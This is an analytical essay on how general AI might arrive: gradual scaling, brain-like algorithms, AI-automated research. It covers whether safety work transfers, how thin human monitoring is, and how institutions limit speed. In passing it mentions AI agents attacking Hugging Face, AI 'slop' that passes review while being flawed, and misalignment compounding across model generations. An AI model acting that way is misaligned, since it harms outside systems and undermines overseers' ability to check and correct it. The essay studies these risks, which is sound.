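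The nearest real case Hanson knew to a team taking over by improving its own tools was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that people could use computers to build ever better computer tools, and by 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming dominant. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to grow similarly, from a lot of knowledge and many separate parts that companies would copy or trade.

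Yudkowsky argued that a few changes to the architecture of a mind can have enormous effects. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet only humans have built cities. He thought Engelbart's project had too little "recursivity", his term for the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to further work. Engelbart's tools made his colleagues somewhat faster but did not change their brains, whereas an AI that improved AI design would be improving the designer.

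Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead, and Yudkowsky agreed with the list. A lead grows when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when firms need supplies from each other or can find out what their rivals are doing. So far the conditions that shrink a lead have mostly prevailed, as Hanson expected. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI built its models on it. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later.

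Yudkowsky was closer than Hanson to predicting which methods would work. Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which people had been entering common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984. Language models instead learned common sense from text, and the same architecture handles poetry, law and programming. But Yudkowsky had pictured a small team succeeding with a clever design, while the companies that succeeded used enormous amounts of data and hardware. Whether AI will recursively improve itself is still undecided, because AI has only recently begun to do much AI research.

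### Extending existing methods

If general AI comes from existing methods, progress will probably be gradual for most of the way, as Hanson describes. Each new model is usually somewhat better than the last, so researchers get a series of weaker systems to learn from. They can study failures while the damage is limited, as it was when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They can also try a remedy on this year's model and see whether it still works on next year's.

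Gradual progress also gives people chances to stop. Pachocki of OpenAI suggested that each company adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan, who welcomes the idea, explains that a company would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. Such limits would also work only for systems that learn to predict text, since an algorithm that never did so would have no pretraining loss and could advance without triggering any of them.

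The main problem is that gradual progress can still be fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the length of software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, down from seven. Suppose models start causing serious problems when they can do a day's work, and become too capable to correct when they can do a month's. Going from 8 hours of work to about 170 takes 4.4 doublings, which would give developers 31 months to respond at the old rate but less than 18 at the new one. They might need most of that time to agree on what had gone wrong.

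Competition makes it harder to use the time. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. If one company stopped alone, another would take the lead. Governments would therefore have to check that everyone had stopped, and Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Even so, a data center with 100,000 chips is much easier to find than one running a new algorithm on a few hundred.

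AI models also gain skills unevenly, so a model can become dangerous in one field while mediocre in others. According to Anthropic, its model Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and defenders then struggled to patch them fast enough. No one would have called that model a general AI, so a government that waited for general AI before acting would have missed the moment when the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities became a security problem.

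Warnings can also be ambiguous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A gradual route is less safe than it seems if informed people can disagree, even afterwards, about whether a warning threshold was crossed.

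### A new foundation could be safer or more sudden

MIRI argued, and Bengio still argues, that new foundations would let designers build in safety from the start and wait to enlarge the system until they understood the small version. This approach also requires other developers to be patient. Safer designs may perform somewhat worse, and a careful team that needs ten years gains little if a rival reaches general AI by existing methods in three.

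A new foundation also need not come from people who care about safety. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom* essays of 2025 explain why he expects his brain-like algorithm to become powerful suddenly. The subtitle of the first essay, "Brain in a box in a basement", recalls the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. His argument goes roughly like this:

- People invented language, science and industry without copying them from anyone, so the human brain must contain a very powerful way of learning.
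- Much of this happens in the cortex, which has a fairly similar structure throughout, so the core algorithm may be relatively simple.
- Language models lack this algorithm, and more scaling will not give it to them.
- Until somebody gets the algorithm nearly right, it will do little that language models can't do better, so few people will pay attention to it.
- Once it does something impressive, very little further work will separate it from superintelligence. Byrnes guesses 0–30 person-years.

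Thirty person-years is a year's work for thirty people. A company could do it before most governments had heard of the algorithm.

Byrnes also thinks that the chips to run such an algorithm already exist, and a rough calculation supports him. In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain, given the right software. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about that many. At that rate, thirty years of learning, or roughly 10^9 seconds, would take about 10^24 operations. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23, and companies have since done much larger runs. A thousand H100s working at 40% efficiency could do 10^24 operations in a month.

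The new algorithm would not need bigger data centers, so a company with 100,000 suitable chips could run roughly 100,000 copies of it as soon as it worked. Progress in language models depended on building bigger data centers, and everyone could watch the models improve in the meantime.

Byrnes expects safety to be harder too. Language models learn much of their decent behavior by imitating people. A brain doesn't learn that way, since hearing someone say something doesn't automatically make the listener say it. On his account, a brain-like AI would do what its built-in rewards make attractive, and would by default pursue its aims ruthlessly. People have innate social drives that make kindness and approval feel rewarding, but nobody knows how to write those drives as a program. Byrnes works on this problem because he thinks it should be solved before anyone develops the algorithm.

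Byrnes's argument has a few weak points. Hanson argues that ideas in AI tend to look simple afterwards, but the early versions usually work badly until many people have fixed many small problems. Evolution has also built adjustments into the brain, and researchers might need a long time to find equivalents. If each full test takes a month and the team needs 20 in a row, the tests alone take 20 months. Byrnes could answer that most bugs would show up in much shorter tests, and that a company with more chips could run the long ones faster.

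A different reply is that if language models keep improving, they will already be doing much of the world's software work and research when the new algorithm arrives. The new method would have to overtake them before it could dominate, and the better they are by then, the smaller the jump in capability would be. They could also help people study and contain the new system, provided that they are trustworthy.

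The estimate of 0–30 person-years is the least certain step in the argument, and the existence of the brain doesn't establish it. But the argument about hardware seems right, and it applies to any new method that needs much less computing power than language models. Alexander's waiting-time argument leaves a decent chance that someone will find such a method within a decade, so it would be a mistake to plan only for gradual progress.

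### Whether safety work carries over

If the method changes, some safety work will still apply. A sandbox that keeps an agent off the internet works for any kind of AI, and a proof that a software library cannot crash stays valid. Other work depends on features of language models. Monitoring a model's reasoning requires that the reasoning be in words, and inoculation prompting requires a model that can be given instructions during training.

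In an online debate with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the alignment researcher John Wentworth said he thinks work on small problems is useful only once somebody has solved a field's central problem. He believes this has happened in deep learning but not in AI safety. He considers it extremely obvious that a new paradigm will arrive before superintelligence, and he asked whether Greenblatt really pictured a computer the size of Jupiter running neural networks and thinking in human sentences. He doesn't expect solutions to today's small problems to carry over to the new paradigm.

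Greenblatt agreed that such a computer would very likely use something totally different, but he doubted that people would have to align it themselves. He thought they only need to align AIs that are just good enough to replace humans at every mental task, and those AIs can then deal with whatever comes next. He thought that with careful use of current strategies, the risk of handing over to even wildly superhuman AI might fall to about 25%, and he could imagine being persuaded that it was considerably lower.

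Wentworth answered that anyone able to hand the work to an AI safely would already have solved the central problem. An AI might produce what he calls slop, work that looks fine on a quick review but isn't. People would have to tell slop from good research and ensure that the AI's successors, and their successors, stayed aligned. Greenblatt asked whether the same would be true if people handed the work to aliens or to another group of humans. Wentworth thought that aliens would get everyone killed through slop, and that with humans it would depend on the details.

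An experiment that Anthropic describes partly supports each of them. The company asked Claude agents to study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The stronger model's performance could fall anywhere between that of its weak supervisor and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. This supports Greenblatt's view, since AI did useful safety research with little help.

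But the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If a result can fail to carry over from small language models to large ones, it is hard to be confident that it would hold for a different kind of AI. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which made the agents' work unusually easy to check, whereas slop is most dangerous where nobody can write such rules.

Greenblatt's fallback is to keep using deep learning because the safety tools work on it, even if another method would be more competitive. Wentworth accepted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen. Competition makes his view more plausible here, since a company would have to turn down a stronger system and trust its rivals to do the same.

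### When AI systems look for the next method

Greenblatt's AIs would do the research themselves, and AI companies have started to move in that direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much of the research AIs do. Anthropic says Claude "led" 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026 (Campbell, 2026), up from less than 1% in February.

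凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic concluded that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI development work. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model development tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the second-highest rating, means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the tasks with full autonomy, but it was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work.

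Claude models rated Claude's contribution, which is an obvious weakness. Claude's share of the work also differs from the gain in speed. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had gone at the old pace, Anthropic would have worked only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the speed of the whole. Anthropic already faces this limit because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. But the limit rises steeply as people's share of the work shrinks. If people did only 5% of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go twenty times as fast.

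METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly thanks to AI, which suggests that AI already speeds up work beyond the tasks it leads. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the researchers spent 11 weeks on the question and interviewed about 15 employees. Their estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of the assessment on trust.

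The estimate surprised even people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, then a first doubling that takes 12 months is followed by one that takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months and another that takes 6.75. If the next doubling takes 2.5 times as much work instead, the times are 12, 15 and 18.75 months, and progress slows down. Much of the old argument about recursive self-improvement is about how much more work each doubling takes, which nobody knows. This calculation also leaves out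 the chips and time for experiments that real research needs. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

None of this shows that AI can find a new foundation. Anthropic argues that it may not need to, since paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already very good at that, but less good at choosing what to work on. Anthropic took 129 cases where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, and had models suggest the next step instead. A judge model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

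A model with mediocre judgment could still find a new method by trying thousands of ideas, as long as small experiments can identify the good ones. Genewein and colleagues list paradigm shifts and recursive improvement as separate pathways from AGI to superintelligence, but here recursive improvement would cause the paradigm shift, because an AI researcher built with existing methods would replace them. People might then understand the new system least just when their old safety tools stopped working on it. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely such scenarios are, but CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which summarises the workshop, still calls automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise".

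Human oversight is already thin compared with the amount of work AI agents do. According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by 凤凰网, its agents made over a billion decisions in August, and a live monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. That may be a sensible use of their time, but it means human oversight mostly relies on software to choose the right transcripts.

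Anthropic worries that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound and become "more frequent but less understood" as models build their successors. Aligned models might instead find safety methods that people have missed, or be wise enough to stop. The company says it is especially uncertain which would happen.

### Institutions as the limit on speed

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on those improvements. They think much of this debate focuses on the wrong issue. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the underlying idea in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute publication that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

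Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years because regulators have to know whether a drug is safe. Ten times as many candidate drugs would therefore not produce ten times as many cures. Kapoor and colleagues want to find out which steps could safely go faster, for example whether computer simulations could replace some tests. They don't treat the slowness of trials as a reason to relax or to defend every existing rule.

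The three researchers also doubt that progress on tasks with clear answers is a good measure of AI's ability to do research. In their trials, they asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. This is a useful correction to METR's estimate, which relies heavily on tasks with clear answers. But models are changing fast enough that the trials will need repeating often, as the researchers plan to do.

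Their view is convincing on the benefits of AI and its effect on most jobs. Anthropic, which expects much faster progress, agrees that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use". Their view is less convincing on the main dangers. A hospital has to approve an AI system before doctors can use it, but OpenAI's agents did not need anyone's approval to attack Hugging Face. Inside an AI company, few institutions can delay the use of a new model for research. Slow adoption elsewhere would help by limiting how much an AI could control at first, but companies have been quick to give agents access to their code and email.

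Kapoor and colleagues would respond with a range of defenses, of which alignment is only one. They consider resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents and recover from them, the most neglected. Unlike most safety research, this advice is useful whichever route leads to general AI. Patched software and well-prepared hospitals would help against both a misused language model and an algorithm nobody has thought of yet. They would probably not be enough against a superintelligence that tried to get past them.

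The table compares the routes assuming that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The entries are rough judgments, and two routes could easily overlap.

| Route | Speed | Warning | Time for safety work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People extend existing methods | Gradual, though abilities may double within months | Good, because weaker models fail first | A few years, on systems much like the final one | Companies see the warnings and carry on |
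| AI systems extend existing methods | Faster, and possibly accelerating | Shorter, and harder for people to follow | Months to a few years, with AI doing much of the work | Slop, and small flaws that grow from one model to the next |
| People build a new foundation for safety | Probably slow | Good, if the designers test small versions first | Long, but only if rivals wait | Someone else gets there first with a riskier method |
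| People discover a brain-like algorithm | Sudden, if Byrnes is right | Little, because early versions look unimpressive | Perhaps months with a real system, and years of theory before that | A powerful agent with rewards that nobody knew how to choose |
| AI systems discover a new method | Could be sudden | Depends on how closely people watch the research | Possibly only months | Safety tools fail when few people understand the new system |
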